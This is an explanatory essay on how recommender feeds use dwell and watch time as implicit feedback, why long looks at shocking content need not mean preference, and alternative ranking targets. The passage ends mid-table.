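# Telling Attention from Preference in Recommender Systems: Dwell Time, Shocking Content and Errors in Implicit Feedback

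## How viewing time becomes a guess about what someone wants

A recommender system is software that picks items, such as videos, posts, news articles or goods for sale, for a particular person from a stock too large for anyone to browse. Most people meet it as a feed, the scrolling list that opens when they start Instagram, LinkedIn or YouTube. The company behind a feed usually wants to fill it with what each person prefers, which for now means what they would choose to see more of. Software can observe people's behaviour but not their preferences, and the behaviour it records most often is how long an item stayed on the screen.

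Engineers divide evidence of what people want into explicit and implicit feedback. Explicit feedback is a judgement that someone states on purpose, such as a star rating, a survey answer or a press of "not interested". Implicit feedback is behaviour that the system records as people use it and treats as evidence of preference, such as clicks, skips and viewing time. Feeds rely mostly on implicit feedback because people volunteer so little explicit feedback. But someone can look at an item for a long time because it catches the eye, without wanting to see another like it. This is called incidental attention, and viewing time alone can't distinguish it from interest.

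### The steps of a feed

LinkedIn has published a fairly complete account of its feed in *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026). When a member opens the app, the system retrieves candidate posts from several sources, some by the member's contacts and some by strangers. A ranking model then separately estimates how likely the member is to like each post, comment on it, share it, or stay on it beyond some threshold of time. A formula combines these estimates into one ranking score per post. The system sorts the posts by score, then adjusts the list according to business rules. The ranking must finish within a few hundred milliseconds.

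The formula is much simpler than the model that supplies it. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Baseline and Incremental*, write Instagram's version as a weighted sum:

score(c) = w₁·p₁(c) + w₂·p₂(c) + … + wₙ·pₙ(c)

Here c is one candidate, each p is a prediction about what this user will do with it, and each w is the weight the company gives that action. Some predictions are probabilities, such as the chance of a like, and others are quantities, such as the expected number of seconds. Instagram's live formula also multiplies some groups of terms together and includes time in several forms, such as the predicted time spent on a post and the probability that this time will exceed ten seconds. The feed code X (2026) published follows the same general pattern with its own weights.

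Facts about users don't determine how many seconds of viewing equal one like, so somebody has to choose how much weight to give each signal. Instagram tunes these weights by Bayesian optimisation, a search procedure that tests settings on live traffic and moves towards those that raise a few company metrics. If those metrics rise with viewing time, the tuning will gradually give viewing time more weight.

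The system then shows the top items, and the user reacts or doesn't. Each showing of one item to one user is an impression, and the impression and the user's response together become a training example for the model. Hertel and colleagues describe how LinkedIn trained the model that their new one replaced. Engineers kept only a random tenth of the impressions without a click, trained the model on three weeks of data, and then updated it every day. The new model is also updated daily. It receives up to 1,000 of a member's most recent recorded impressions, in order, each followed by the member's actions, and learns to predict those actions. The time someone spends on an item can therefore affect what the system shows them the next day.

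### What the timer records

Dwell time is how long an item stays in view before the user moves on, but platforms start and stop the timer at different points. In a statement quoted by Social Media Today, LinkedIn said it starts the timer when at least half of a post is visible and uses a second timer for the time after a click. *Yourfeed* (2022) describes a research platform that imitates a social feed and records how long each post is viewable. According to *Time Matters* (2024), Microsoft's news service MSN stops the timer for an article when the reader leaves the page, but measures dwell time for a video as the total duration of playback.

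For video, the more common term is watch time, the number of seconds played to the user. The completion rate is watch time divided by the length of the video. A "view" is a much weaker measure than either. According to Digiday, LinkedIn defines it as two continuous seconds of playback with at least half the video on screen.

All of these timers track the state of the screen and cannot detect whether anyone is looking at it. The times they record also depend on things that have little to do with the item. In a pilot study with 876 participants, *Yourfeed* found that people spent the most time on the top post and the least on the bottom one, so position alone probably adds some seconds. Hertel and colleagues found that looking at the first post in a session for more than 15 seconds makes similar looks at later posts more likely, presumably in part because of how much time the person has at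 that moment.

*LiRank* (2024) describes how LinkedIn's engineers stopped trying to predict how many seconds a member would spend on a post, because that measure was noisy. They instead predicted whether the member would spend longer on it than a high percentile, such as the 90th, of views of comparable posts. Comparable posts have a similar feed position, content type and platform, and the system recalculates the distributions of viewing time daily. This removes much of the noise. The stated purpose was to capture "passive but positive engagement", but exceeding the percentile shows only that the engagement was passive, because an unusually long look at a photograph can exceed it whether the member found the photograph upsetting or welcome.

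### Why platforms turned to time

Viewing time is appealing partly because almost every impression yields some, even from people who never press anything. Search Engine Journal reported LinkedIn's reasoning that clicks and reactions are scarce among passive readers and also binary, so a click followed by an immediate return counts the same as one followed by ten minutes of reading.

Facebook arrived at a similar view by asking its users. Yu and Tas (2015), in *Taking Into Account Time Spent on Stories*, explained that people often found a post meaningful without liking, commenting on or sharing it. For example, many people want to read news of a serious event, but few want to "like" it. Facebook therefore began to use the time a post spent on screen. Because ten seconds might reflect enjoyment or a slow connection, Yu and Tas compared each post with others the same person had looked at. In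 their example, a user enjoys reading a cousin's long account of a trip but doesn't react to it. From the longer look, they wrote, "we infer that it was something you found interesting", and similar posts may then appear higher in the feed. The inference is reasonable for the cousin's post but fits serious news less well, since someone can want to know about one disaster without wanting to see more disasters in their feed.

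The other motive was clickbait, meaning headlines and preview images that attract a click and then disappoint. Web search already had a popular rule of thumb for this, described in *Modeling Dwell Time to Predict Click-level Satisfaction* (Kim, Awadallah and colleagues, 2014), which counted a click as good only if the searcher stayed on the page for about 30 seconds or more. Facebook's *News Feed FYI* (2014) reports a survey in which people preferred, 80% of the time, headlines that helped them decide whether to read an article. Facebook adopted the idea from web search for its feed and began to count a quick return from a link against that link.

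YouTube rebuilt its recommendations around viewing time. In 2012 it told creators that its old system had rewarded videos for attracting clicks, which led to misleading thumbnails, and that it would now favour videos that led to more watching over a whole visit. It also stated the assumption behind the change: "If viewers are watching more YouTube, it signals to us that they're happier". Views immediately fell by 20%, YouTube recalled in a 2021 retrospective, and the company accepted the loss. In the same retrospective, YouTube conceded that "not all watchtime is equal" and mentioned late nights spent on random videos that the viewer might regret.

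Viewing time is useful against clickbait because someone who leaves after three seconds has probably not found what the headline promised. But the industry also adopted a weaker inference, that someone who stays a long time is satisfied.

### The Yahoo study

A 2014 study by Yi and colleagues at Yahoo Labs, which did much to establish dwell time as a target for recommendation, shows both steps. The researchers analysed records of how people used the Yahoo home page, then changed the recommendation algorithm to optimise for dwell time instead of clicks. According to MarTech's *Yahoo Scientists*, a news report from the time, dwell time rose and so did the click-through rate, the share of impressions that end in a click. The higher click-through rate was more surprising because the new system no longer aimed at clicks. The researchers suggested that people may have liked the recommended articles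 better and come back to click on more of them. They described dwell time as "a proxy to user satisfaction for recommended content" that could complement or even replace clicks.

That is decent evidence that clicks alone were a poor target. It is weaker evidence of satisfaction, because both measures that improved track behaviour rather than readers' opinions of the articles. The study also found that many things besides liking affected viewing time. People spent less time on phones and tablets than on desktop computers, and less on slideshows than on articles. Viewing time rose with article length up to about 1,000 words, after which length made little difference. It was longest for politics and science, and shortest for food and entertainment. If viewing time were read as preference, that would mean Yahoo's visitors cared least for food and entertainment, but it may only mean that a recipe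 is quick to read.

Comparing dwell times only across similar articles and devices can remove some of these effects. But it cannot distinguish an absorbed reader from an appalled one when both spend 90 seconds on the same article, on the same kind of device. The Yahoo researchers left for a later post the question of whether a system tuned to dwell time would bring people back over the long run.

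Companies have since gathered evidence on that question, which helps explain why platforms still use viewing time. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) reports that several platforms have kept some users on roughly chronological feeds for months or years. Those users spent substantially less time on the platform and were less likely to keep using it. They were compared with users who received the full production ranking, which includes much besides predicted engagement. The paper also counts all recorded actions on an item as "engagement", including viewing time, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of viewing time.

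In an Instagram experiment, Chen and colleagues compared a ranking formula without the ten-second prediction to one that included it at its usual weight. Including it raised time spent on the feed by 1.286% and the number of separate visits by 0.029%. At Instagram's size, even a small rise in visits matters to the company. Neither number measures whether people welcomed the extra time.

### Three videos

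Suppose a user watches three short videos. The first is a 30-second clip of a crash, which the user watches in horror for 20 seconds. The second is a 60-second guitar lesson. The user is glad to have found it and watches 12 seconds. The third is a 10-second joke, and the user watches 9 seconds.

| Video | Length | Watch time | Completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash clip | 30 s | 20 s | 67% |
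| Guitar lesson | 60 s | 12 s | 20% |
| Joke | 10 s | 9 s | 90% |

Raw watch time ranks the crash first, the lesson second and the joke third. Completion rate ranks the joke first, the crash second and the lesson last, even though the lesson is the only video the user was glad to find. A yes-or-no test at ten seconds passes the crash and the lesson but fails the joke, which is too short to exceed ten seconds in a single play. There are better ways to correct for length, but the table does not record the user's horror, and no calculation from its columns can recover it. In *Mend the Measurement Gap*, a study of YouTube Shorts, Chang, Montazer and colleagues (2026) make the general point that the same observed behaviour can come from enjoyment, passive consumption or inattention. A short watch is also ambiguous, since it may mean dislike or quick satisfaction.

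Adding other signals to the ranking score may not be enough to put the lesson first. Suppose the score is 0.1 points for each expected second plus 5 points multiplied by the probability of a like, with the same expected watch times as before. The crash has a 1% chance of a like, the lesson 10% and the joke 8%. (All of these numbers are invented.) The crash scores 2.0 + 0.05 = 2.05, the lesson 1.2 + 0.5 = 1.7, and the joke 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3. The crash still ranks first, even though the user is ten times as likely to like the lesson. The weight on likes would have to rise from 5 to about 9 before the lesson overtook it. Because likes are so rare, even a large relative difference in the chance of a like changes the score by only a few points, whereas every impression produces some watch time.

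The model then trains on the new viewing data. Because the user watched a crash for 20 seconds, it predicts long viewing times for similar clips, and the next feed contains three of them instead of one. Suppose the user turns away a little sooner this time and watches each for 15 seconds. That adds 45 seconds of viewing time for crashes, and the average per clip is still above the 12 seconds for the lesson, so crashes stay in the feed. The model's prediction of long viewing times was roughly correct, so it performs well when judged by how accurately it predicts behaviour, but the user now sees more crashes than they ever wanted.

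Researchers call this a feedback loop. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) explains that a system's recommendations shape what users do, their behavior becomes the training data, and that data shapes the next recommendations, so an early bias accumulates. The 2025 review *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* adds that only recommended items receive feedback. In the example, each extra crash clip takes a place that another guitar lesson might have had, and the user can't show interest in a lesson that never appears.

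How strong the feedback loop is in practice depends on the system and on what people do in it. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) modelled an online shop whose recommender retrained periodically on its customers' purchases. Individual customers came to buy a wider range of items, while demand across all customers concentrated on fewer items. So a loop does not necessarily narrow what each person receives. However, this result may not apply to recommenders trained on viewing time, because buying something is more deliberate than failing to look away from it.

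## Why people look longer at things they do not want more of

The user in the last example watched a crash clip for 20 seconds out of horror. The clip might have played just as long for someone who knew the road, suspected a fake, or had put the phone down to answer the door. Only some of these people would want to see another clip like it.

### Eight causes of a long look

The last column of this table rests partly on judgement, because researchers have studied some of the causes far more than others.

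| Cause | Example | Does it predict a wish for more? |
|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment | A guitar lesson, watched to the end | Usually |
| Surprise | A headline that the reader did not expect | Sometimes, though the next one like it will be less surprising |
| Threat | News of a burglary in the next street | The reader wants this news, but not necessarily a feed of burglaries |
| Disgust | A close-up of an infected wound | Rarely |
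| Disbelief and checking | A photograph that looks doctored | No |
| Confusion | A chart without labels | No |
| Slow reading | A long post in the reader's second language | It tells us nothing either way |
| A phone left on the table | Any item | It tells us nothing either way |

A long look can have several causes at once, as when someone reads a frightening article slowly. Engineers can filter out many cases where someone put the phone down and left it open by ignoring very long times, but this doesn't remove looks caused by disgust, disbelief or confusion, which are of ordinary length.

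Some of this looking is barely voluntary. In an experiment in *Disgust memory enhancement extends to more accurate memory*, participants had to respond to a line that appeared with an image. They took about 38 milliseconds longer when the image was disgusting than when it was neutral, and 17 milliseconds longer than when it was frightening. Delays this short can't explain a 20-second look, but they show that disgusting images distract people who are trying to do something else. Pleasant images can do this too. *Emotion Modulation of Visual Attention* reports that people missed a target more often when it came soon after an erotic picture than when it came soon after other emotional pictures, and suggests "shock value" as a possible reason.

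### Viewing time in the laboratory

Psychologists timed how long people look at pictures well before feeds existed. They usually take photographs from a standard collection that ranges from babies to household objects to mutilated bodies, and ask people to rate their reactions on two scales. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant the reaction is, and arousal is how calm or excited the person feels, whether pleasantly or not.

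Lang, Greenwald and colleagues (1993), in *Looking at pictures*, showed people 21 colour photographs for six seconds each while recording their heart rate, facial muscle activity and the electrical conductance of their skin, which rises with sweating. They also measured how long people chose to look at the pictures. Facial expressions followed pleasantness, but viewing time and ratings of interest followed arousal. A factor analysis, which groups measures that rise and fall together, placed viewing time with skin conductance, interest and arousal, while facial expressions, heart rate and pleasantness formed a separate group. Facebook may well have been right to infer from a long look that a user had found a post "interesting", but people in this experiment tended to find a picture interesting when it stirred them, which both pleasant and unpleasant pictures could do.

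Other laboratories also repeatedly found that people spent as long on unpleasant pictures as on pleasant ones. Kron, Pilkiw and colleagues (2014), in *Spending One's Time*, suspected that the instructions were partly responsible. Participants in the older experiments knew they were supposed to look for as long as they liked, which might have led them to study a horrible picture they would otherwise have skipped. Kron and colleagues therefore hid what they were measuring. In four experiments with 162 students in Toronto, they attached an electrode, said it was recording heart rate, and asked the students to press the space bar to move through 95 pictures. Some students were seeing the pictures for the first time, and others had already seen each one briefly.

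With familiar pictures, the students looked longest at those they found pleasant and least at those they found unpleasant. Having seen a picture once for half a second was enough to produce this pattern. With new pictures, the researchers found no reliable link between pleasantness and viewing time. Students looked longer at arousing pictures and at visually complex ones, such as a busy scene rather than a single object.

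Arousing pictures in this collection also tend to be more complex, so the effects of arousal and complexity are hard to separate. After Kron and colleagues adjusted for complexity, arousal no longer had a significant effect on first looks in the combined data. Pleasantness now had a significant effect, although the effect was clear in only one of the three experiments that measured first looks. So the older conclusion that arousal drives viewing time is probably too simple. People may spend much of a first look working out what the picture shows. Kron and colleagues also suggest that people explore something new before they avoid it, as rodents do in an unfamiliar and unpleasant place.

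This matters for feeds because most of what they show is new to the user, so a recommender learns mainly from first looks. In these experiments, first looks were the poorest guide to what people found pleasant. The comparison with feeds is loose because the students viewed still photographs in a laboratory, without sound, captions or friends' names. The setting can also change viewing times a great deal. Kron's students spent less than 3.5 seconds on average on pictures of mutilated bodies, while participants given the usual instructions in an earlier study spent more than 7.5 seconds. The two studies also differed in other ways.

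People behave differently when they have to choose what to see again, and that choice is much closer to preference than failing to look away. In *Predicting affective choice*, Suri, Sheppes and Gross (2013) built a model that predicts choices from valence and arousal together. It also predicted which news articles people would pick from their headlines. In one version of the task, which Kron and colleagues describe, people chose which of two pictures to view a second time. They mostly picked the pleasant one, though arousal had some influence of its own.

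### Choosing to see something horrible

People do not always pick the pleasant picture, even when they can choose freely. In *Choosing the negative*, Oosterwijk (2017) studied morbid curiosity. She uses the term for curiosity about death, violence or harm, and does not imply that it is unhealthy. She did not want to rely on viewing time, because a long look can also come from vigilance or anxiety. For instance, people with a spider phobia find it hard to shift their attention away from a picture of a spider.

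She instead gave students in Amsterdam a series of choices between two small images, shown for two seconds. The picture the student picked then filled the screen for four seconds. The unpleasant pictures showed scenes of violence or death involving several people, close-ups of injuries or dead bodies, or threatening animals or insects. In the second study, the alternatives had similar content and layout. For example, a fight might appear beside a group waiting for a bus. The third study replaced the small images with short written descriptions, which are more like headlines. The analyses covered 50, 50 and 73 students, and the table gives the share of choices that went to the unpleasant picture.

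| Unpleasant picture | Alternative | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence or death among people | Neutral | 62% | 58% | 67% |
| Violence or death among people | Pleasant | – | 43% | 47% |
| Injury or dead body, close up | Neutral | 43% | 36% | 35% |
| Injury or dead body, close up | Pleasant | – | 35% | 32% |
| Threatening animal or insect | Neutral | 35% | 39% | – |
| Threatening animal or insect | Pleasant | – | 30% | – |

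Students chose scenes of human violence more often than neutral pictures, although the 58% rate in the second study was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. They did not choose these scenes more often than pleasant ones. They chose close-ups of gore less often, but still about a third of the time, even though they could have avoided them with a single key press. Students also differed widely, with some never choosing an unpleasant picture and others always doing so. The information sheet had warned about shocking material, so the most squeamish students may not have taken part.

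Students who chose more of one kind of unpleasant picture generally rated that kind as more interesting. However, Oosterwijk found no link between their choices and how intense they found the pictures, which counts against the idea that they only wanted a thrill. She suggests that they may have wanted information. On one theory, curiosity is a gap between what someone knows and what they want to know. Someone who sees a picture of people standing around a body, for example, is likely to wonder what happened and who the people are. If that theory is right, a person can badly want to see one picture and not want a second, because the first has answered their question. But the students chose such pictures repeatedly within a session, so one picture evidently does not always satisfy their curiosity.

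Oosterwijk, Snoek and colleagues (2020), in *Choosing to view morbid information involves reward circuitry*, scanned participants' brains during a similar task. Participants read a description of a picture, then decided whether to see it or only a blurred version. They chose to see 80.6% of the negative pictures and 94.8% of the positive ones. The rate for negative pictures is much higher than in the earlier studies, probably because a blur is a duller alternative than another photograph. The striatum, a part of the brain that responds to rewards, was more active when participants chose a negative picture than when they chose a positive one. The researchers found this difference while participants were reading the description, but not once the picture was on the screen. They describe morbid curiosity as a state of conflict in which people want information "without predicting that they will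 like the information". A feed that records only the choice and the viewing time would treat this curiosity the same as liking.

### An experiment with a news feed

Most of these experiments used isolated pictures. In *Quantifying attention via dwell time and engagement*, Lin, Pennycook and colleagues (2022) measured both looking and liking in a simulated social feed. They recruited 644 Americans online, of whom 628 finished. Each participant scrolled through 90 news items, drawn from a pool that was half true and half false, and 30 opinion pieces and tabloid stories. Participants were asked to browse as usual and to indicate for each post whether they would consider sharing it. They could press "like" or "share", but nobody else saw the result.

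A separate group of 872 people rated the posts on eight features, including how surprising, provocative, informative and likely to be true they were. The researchers condensed these ratings into two scores for each post. The credibility score was high for posts that raters found true, informative and familiar. The sensationalism score was high for posts they found surprising and provocative, and lower for posts they thought were true.

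Pressing a button takes time, so a post that someone likes stays on the screen longer even if it gets no extra attention. To correct for this, Lin and colleagues estimated how much time each press added for each participant and subtracted it. They also discarded looks of more than 30 seconds or less than 0.15 seconds, along with the first three and last three posts in each feed.

They then ran two regressions, one predicting how long a participant looked at a post and the other whether the participant liked or shared it. The table gives the regression coefficients as percentages. The odds of a like or share are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A standard deviation measures spread, and a post one standard deviation above the average in sensationalism is more sensational than roughly five posts in six.

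| Difference between posts | Viewing time | Odds of a like or share |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation more sensational | 4% longer | 20% lower |
| One standard deviation more credible | 2% shorter | 24% higher |
| Liked or shared, compared with neither | 36% longer | – |
| One standard deviation longer look | – | 43% higher |

(The paper's text swaps the labels of the two scores in places, but its tables are consistent.)

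People looked longer at sensational posts but were less likely to press anything on them. They did the reverse with credible posts. The difference in time was very small. The coefficient for sensationalism was 0.038 on a logarithmic scale, which adds about 0.4 seconds to a ten-second look. The correlation between a post's sensationalism and its average viewing time was 0.17, so sensationalism accounted for about 3% of the variation in average viewing time between posts.

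The results also give some support for using viewing time as a sign of preference. People looked much longer at posts they liked or shared, even after the correction for hand movement, and they were more likely to like or share a post the longer they looked at it. This link was slightly stronger for sensational posts. For a post one standard deviation above the average in sensationalism, a longer look raised the odds of a like or share by about 52%, compared with 43% for an average post.

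The coefficients of the first regression imply that a one-standard-deviation increase in sensationalism lengthened looks by about 6% when the participant liked or shared the post, but by only about 1% when they did neither. One would expect the opposite pattern if people were mainly staring at sensational posts they didn't want.

The likes and shares are also an imperfect measure of preference. They were hypothetical, and asking people whether they would share a story may make them think about its accuracy and their own reputation. Someone might decline to share a lurid story and still enjoy reading it, just as Facebook's users wanted to read serious news that they would not "like". The experiment gives good evidence that looking and endorsing depend on different things, but it doesn't establish which is closer to what people want to see.

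A 4% difference could still matter in a feed. Ranking picks a few posts from many candidates, so it can select ones far from average. If the effect kept growing at the same rate, people would look about 12% longer at a post three standard deviations above average in sensationalism. A model that learns from millions of impressions could easily detect that difference. However, Lin's participants saw posts chosen at random, so only audits of live platforms can show whether ranking favors such posts in practice.

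### Some people do want it

Someone defending viewing time as a measure of preference could object that it is condescending to discount long looks at shocking content. Many people like horror films and true crime, and a feed that discounted the time they spend on them would replace their taste with someone else's.

There is decent evidence for this view. *People are curious about immoral and morally ambiguous others* (Wylie and Gantman, 2023) found that, among the most widely watched Netflix shows in the United States over five months, people spent more hours on those with more immoral protagonists. Hours spent on a series are better evidence of preference than a pause in a feed, because viewers usually have to keep coming back. However, the comparison covers only shows that were already popular, and those with immoral protagonists may differ in other ways, such as having better plots. In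 a further experiment, people chose whom to learn more about and preferred the morally extreme, whether good or bad, which shows a taste for extremes more than for immorality. An interest in fictional murderers also doesn't imply a wish to see real injuries.

Some people also have more appetite for such material than others. *It matters what you see*, an article about graphic images of war and terror, cites a meta-analysis in which men reported more enjoyment of graphic violence in the media, as did people with lower empathy, more aggressiveness or a stronger taste for intense sensations. The appeal varies even among people who seek out frightening material. *The role of excitement and enjoyment* concludes from ratings of horror film scenes that being excited by a scene and enjoying it are separate reactions with somewhat different causes.

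Other people look at terrible images for reasons unrelated to enjoyment. *It matters what you see* suggests that people who share an identity with the victims of an attack may feel compelled to bear witness. It describes a survey of a representative sample of Americans five days after the 2016 massacre on Latin Night at Pulse, a gay nightclub in Orlando. Respondents who were LGBTQ+ or Hispanic reported more acute stress, and their greater exposure to coverage of the massacre partly accounted for the difference. A survey like this can't establish that the coverage caused the stress. But someone could want to follow the news, spend a long time looking at all of it, and still prefer that their feed show them no more.

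The hardest cases are people who both want the material and don't. In *'Falling down the rabbit hole'*, young people with eating disorders talked about such content on TikTok. Some knew how the algorithm worked but watched anyway, out of what one called "morbid curiosity", and then found more of it in their feeds, to their harm. One participant said she was tempted to open an account that posted this material and felt disappointed in herself for doing so. Another deliberately sought out distressing content to keep the disorder going. Interviews can't show how common this experience is, but these show that a deliberate choice to watch doesn't establish what someone would want on reflection. Some researchers model this conflict as two selves with different wants.

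### How much a long look is worth

A long look is evidence of preference, but its strength depends on how often people also look long at unwanted items of the same kind. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a user wants more posts like 30 of every 100 about cookery, and the same proportion of those about accidents. With cookery, the user looks for a long time at 60% of the wanted posts and 20% of the unwanted ones. That makes 18 long looks at wanted posts and 14 at unwanted ones, so after a long look, the chance that the user wants more posts like that one rises from 30% to 56%.

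Accidents are harder to look away from, and the user looks for a long time at 60% of both the welcome and the unwelcome posts about them. This gives 18 long looks at welcome posts and 42 at unwelcome ones. The chance that the user wants more after a long look is therefore 18 in 60, or 30%, the same as before the look. A system that applied one rule to both subjects would put the chance at 39%, which is too low for cookery and too high for accidents. The numbers would be different for a horror fan, and a long look at something gruesome might be quite informative.

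Collecting more viewing data does not solve this. Phones are left on tables largely by chance, so their effect on the comparison between subjects shrinks as the data accumulate, whereas accidents systematically draw longer looks. After a million impressions, the system will estimate very precisely how long people look at accidents, but the viewing times alone still won't show how many of those people would have chosen to see another.

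## Deciding what should count as preference

A team has to decide what viewing time should estimate before it can correct for the time people spend watching crash clips. If the goal is to predict how long someone will watch the next clip, an accurate prediction needs no correction. If the goal is to show people what they enjoy, ranking by that same prediction puts the wrong clip first. A team that wanted to serve people's considered values might even keep some of the crash clips and drop the joke clip.

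Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that research on these systems often confuses behaviour, preferences and values. Behaviour is what people do, preferences can differ between impulse and reflection, and values change over time. Lerman also argues that fast, emotional reactions are easier to predict than considered judgements because they are more frequent and more alike from person to person. If so, a model selected for accurate prediction will mostly learn those reactions.

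### Inferring wants from actions

Most feeds rely on what economists call revealed preference, the assumption that people's choices show what they want. In *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice*, Stafford explains its appeal with the example of people who say they would pay more for healthy food but order the cheap burger at every meal. The assumption is also convenient for companies that run feeds, because they don't have to decide what is good for anyone.

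Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, use the example of a party to show how the assumption can fail. A guest absent-mindedly empties a bowl of potato chips, and the host concludes that the guest wants more and refills it. The guest finishes that bowl too, and goes home having eaten more than they wanted. The host meant well and observed the guest correctly, but drew the wrong conclusion. The same conclusion would probably have been right if the bowl had held salad.

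The platform in their model also aims only to benefit its users, but it can observe only how long they stay. Any harm in the model therefore comes from misreading behaviour, not from pursuing advertising revenue.

### A user with two selves

Kleinberg and colleagues describe a user as two decision-makers, which they call system 1 and system 2. The impulsive self (system 1) reacts to the current item. If the item appeals to it, the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to leave. If not, the reflective self (system 2) decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app at all, and takes into account how the impulsive self is likely to behave. Four quantities determine what happens:

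- *p*, the moreishness of the content, is the chance that an item appeals to the impulsive self.
- *q*, its span, is the chance after each item that the reflective self still wants more.
- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it still wants more.
- *W* is the value of whatever else the user could have done in the time one item takes.

A visit has two phases. While the reflective self wants more, the user sees 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. After that, the user has had enough, but the impulsive self may carry on for another p/(1 − p) items on average. These bring no value, and each costs W in lost time. Adding the phases gives:

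expected time = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Time here is a number of items. If the expected benefit is negative, the user stays away and both quantities are zero.

The table applies the formulas to three feeds, with invented numbers and W set to 1. The padded course covers the same material as the guitar lessons in more videos.

| Feed | p | q | v | Expected time | Expected benefit |
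|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guitar lessons | 0.2 | 0.75 | 3 | 4.25 | 7.75 |
| Padded guitar course | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2 | 5.25 | 4.75 |
| Crash clips | 0.75 | 0.75 | 2 | 7 | 1 |

Ranking by time puts the crash clips first and the lessons last, and ranking by benefit reverses the order. The person watching crashes gains 4 while they are still interested, then loses 3 because they can't stop. The padded course is no harder to leave than the lessons, but it takes longer and provides less benefit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever maximising time leaves the user worse off than maximising benefit would, the time-maximising content is either more moreish, like the crash clips, or has a longer span and a lower value, like the padded course.

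If the platform now finds even more gripping crash clips and raises p to 0.8, expected time rises from 7 to 8 and expected benefit falls to zero. If p rises any further, the user stops coming. The company would see time climb steadily and then collapse, a pattern Kleinberg and colleagues compare to heavy users suddenly deleting their accounts.

The two goals nearly coincide when no item is very moreish and all items are about equally valuable, because longer visits then mostly mean that people wanted to stay. Some moreishness can also be good for users if it comes with value. If v in the crash example were 2 + p, raising p from 0 to 0.5 would increase the benefit from 4 to 5, but raising it further to 0.8 would reduce the benefit to 3.2. Visits would lengthen from 4 to 5 to 8, so the platform could not tell from visit length when to stop raising p.

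The model leaves out habits, and it counts items rather than the seconds spent on each. Its most debatable feature is that it gives no value to the impulsive self's pleasure. By its definition, someone who laughs at silly videos for half an hour longer than they meant to has only lost time. Kleinberg and colleagues say they side with the reflective self, but this is a value judgement that the mathematics doesn't establish.

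### Inferring benefit from return visits

If visits get longer while fewer people open the app, the content is probably moreish. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024) build on this idea in *System-2 Recommenders*. They propose ignoring what people do during a visit and inferring benefit from when they come back. They reason that a gripping but worthless visit may bring someone back soon, while a useful one keeps them more likely to return long afterwards.

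They model visits with a Hawkes process, a type of statistical model in which each event temporarily makes further events more likely. Seismologists use similar models for aftershocks. The rate at which a user opens the app at time t is:

rate(t) = μ + the sum over past visits of [a₁β₁e^(−β₁(t − s)) + a₂β₂e^(−β₂(t − s))]

Here μ is the user's baseline rate and s is the time of a past visit. Each visit adds an impulsive boost, which fades at rate β₁, and a boost from real benefit, which fades more slowly at rate β₂. Their sizes, a₁ and a₂, depend on how well the items in that visit matched two hidden profiles of the user, one of what they find moreish and one of what benefits them. The method fits both profiles to the recorded visits, then ranks items by the benefit profile alone.

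In most of their simulations, β₁ is 4 and β₂ is 1. If a visit's boosts from impulse and benefit are the same size overall, the impulsive boost is four times as strong as the other when the visit ends, but one unit of time later the boost from benefit is five times as strong as the impulsive one. Quick returns are therefore mostly evidence of impulse, and later returns are mostly evidence of benefit.

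Agarwal and colleagues prove that enough data will reveal both profiles, but only under several assumptions. Benefit must fade more slowly than impulse, the system must already know the features of every item, and the user must have seen a wide enough range of items. What the user sees on a visit also must not depend on when they visited before. A feed updated from recent visits probably breaks this last assumption.

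They tested the method only on data simulated from their own model. It recovered the profiles well when the two rates of fading were far apart, and very badly when the rates were equal. One of these experiments used 1,024 samples of 1,000 visits each, or about a million visits by a single simulated user. Someone who opened an app 20 times a day would need 140 years to produce that much data. They suggest pooling data from similar users. This would help, but the profiles would then describe a group rather than a person.

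People may also keep returning to something that does them no good, and Agarwal and colleagues say they do not model long-term addiction. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) offers some evidence from a real platform that unwanted viewing drives people away. It links unwanted engagement to lower satisfaction and retention, and reports that relabelling this engagement in the training data measurably raised the share of users who came back the next day. But impulse may still explain some next-day returns. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix, assumes but does not show that higher retention "should reflect greater consumer welfare". That assumption is more plausible for a subscription that people pay for every month than for a free app they open by reflex.

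### How much effort it takes to steer a feed

A company could keep time spent as its target and leave users to train the feed by refusing what they don't want. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, works out how far ahead a user would have to plan for such refusals to be worthwhile. In this model, the user's reflective self decides whether to engage with an item and their impulsive self determines for how long. The system maximises engagement. It offers a tempting item, which holds every user's attention longer, and a rewarding item, which would benefit some users more.

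Refusing the tempting item signals what the user wants, but the user gives up whatever they would have got from it. If enough other users really do want the tempting item, refusing it pays only for someone who plans ahead by more than this number of recommendations:

reward of the better item / (reward of the better item − reward of the tempting item)

The user must look more than 5 recommendations ahead if the rewards are 10 and 8, and more than 10 ahead if they are 10 and 9, so steering is hardest when the tempting item is nearly as good as the one the user prefers. Users who look less far ahead do best by accepting the tempting item every time, so the system never learns that they wanted something else.

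Shirali also finds that a button that requires a little effort from the user, such as an extra click to show disinterest, makes steering easier. Suppose the rewards are 10 and 8, the tempting item holds attention twice as long as the other, and the click reduces the user's reward by 1 unit. The required horizon then falls from 5 recommendations to 3.5.

This theoretical result assumes that users know their rewards and that the system knows their strategies. It also fits the crash clip poorly. If the clip is worth nothing to the user, the threshold falls to a single recommendation, so anyone who plans ahead at all should refuse it. But the user never decided whether to watch, because the clip began to play and they couldn't look away. Real users may therefore find a feed harder to steer than the formula suggests.

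### Five possible targets

If dwell time is a poor target, a company can use several others. The table applies five of them to the crash clip, for a user who watched it in horror and for one who drives along that road every day. The answers are judgements about plausible users, not data.

| Target | Horrified user | Daily driver |
|---|---|---|
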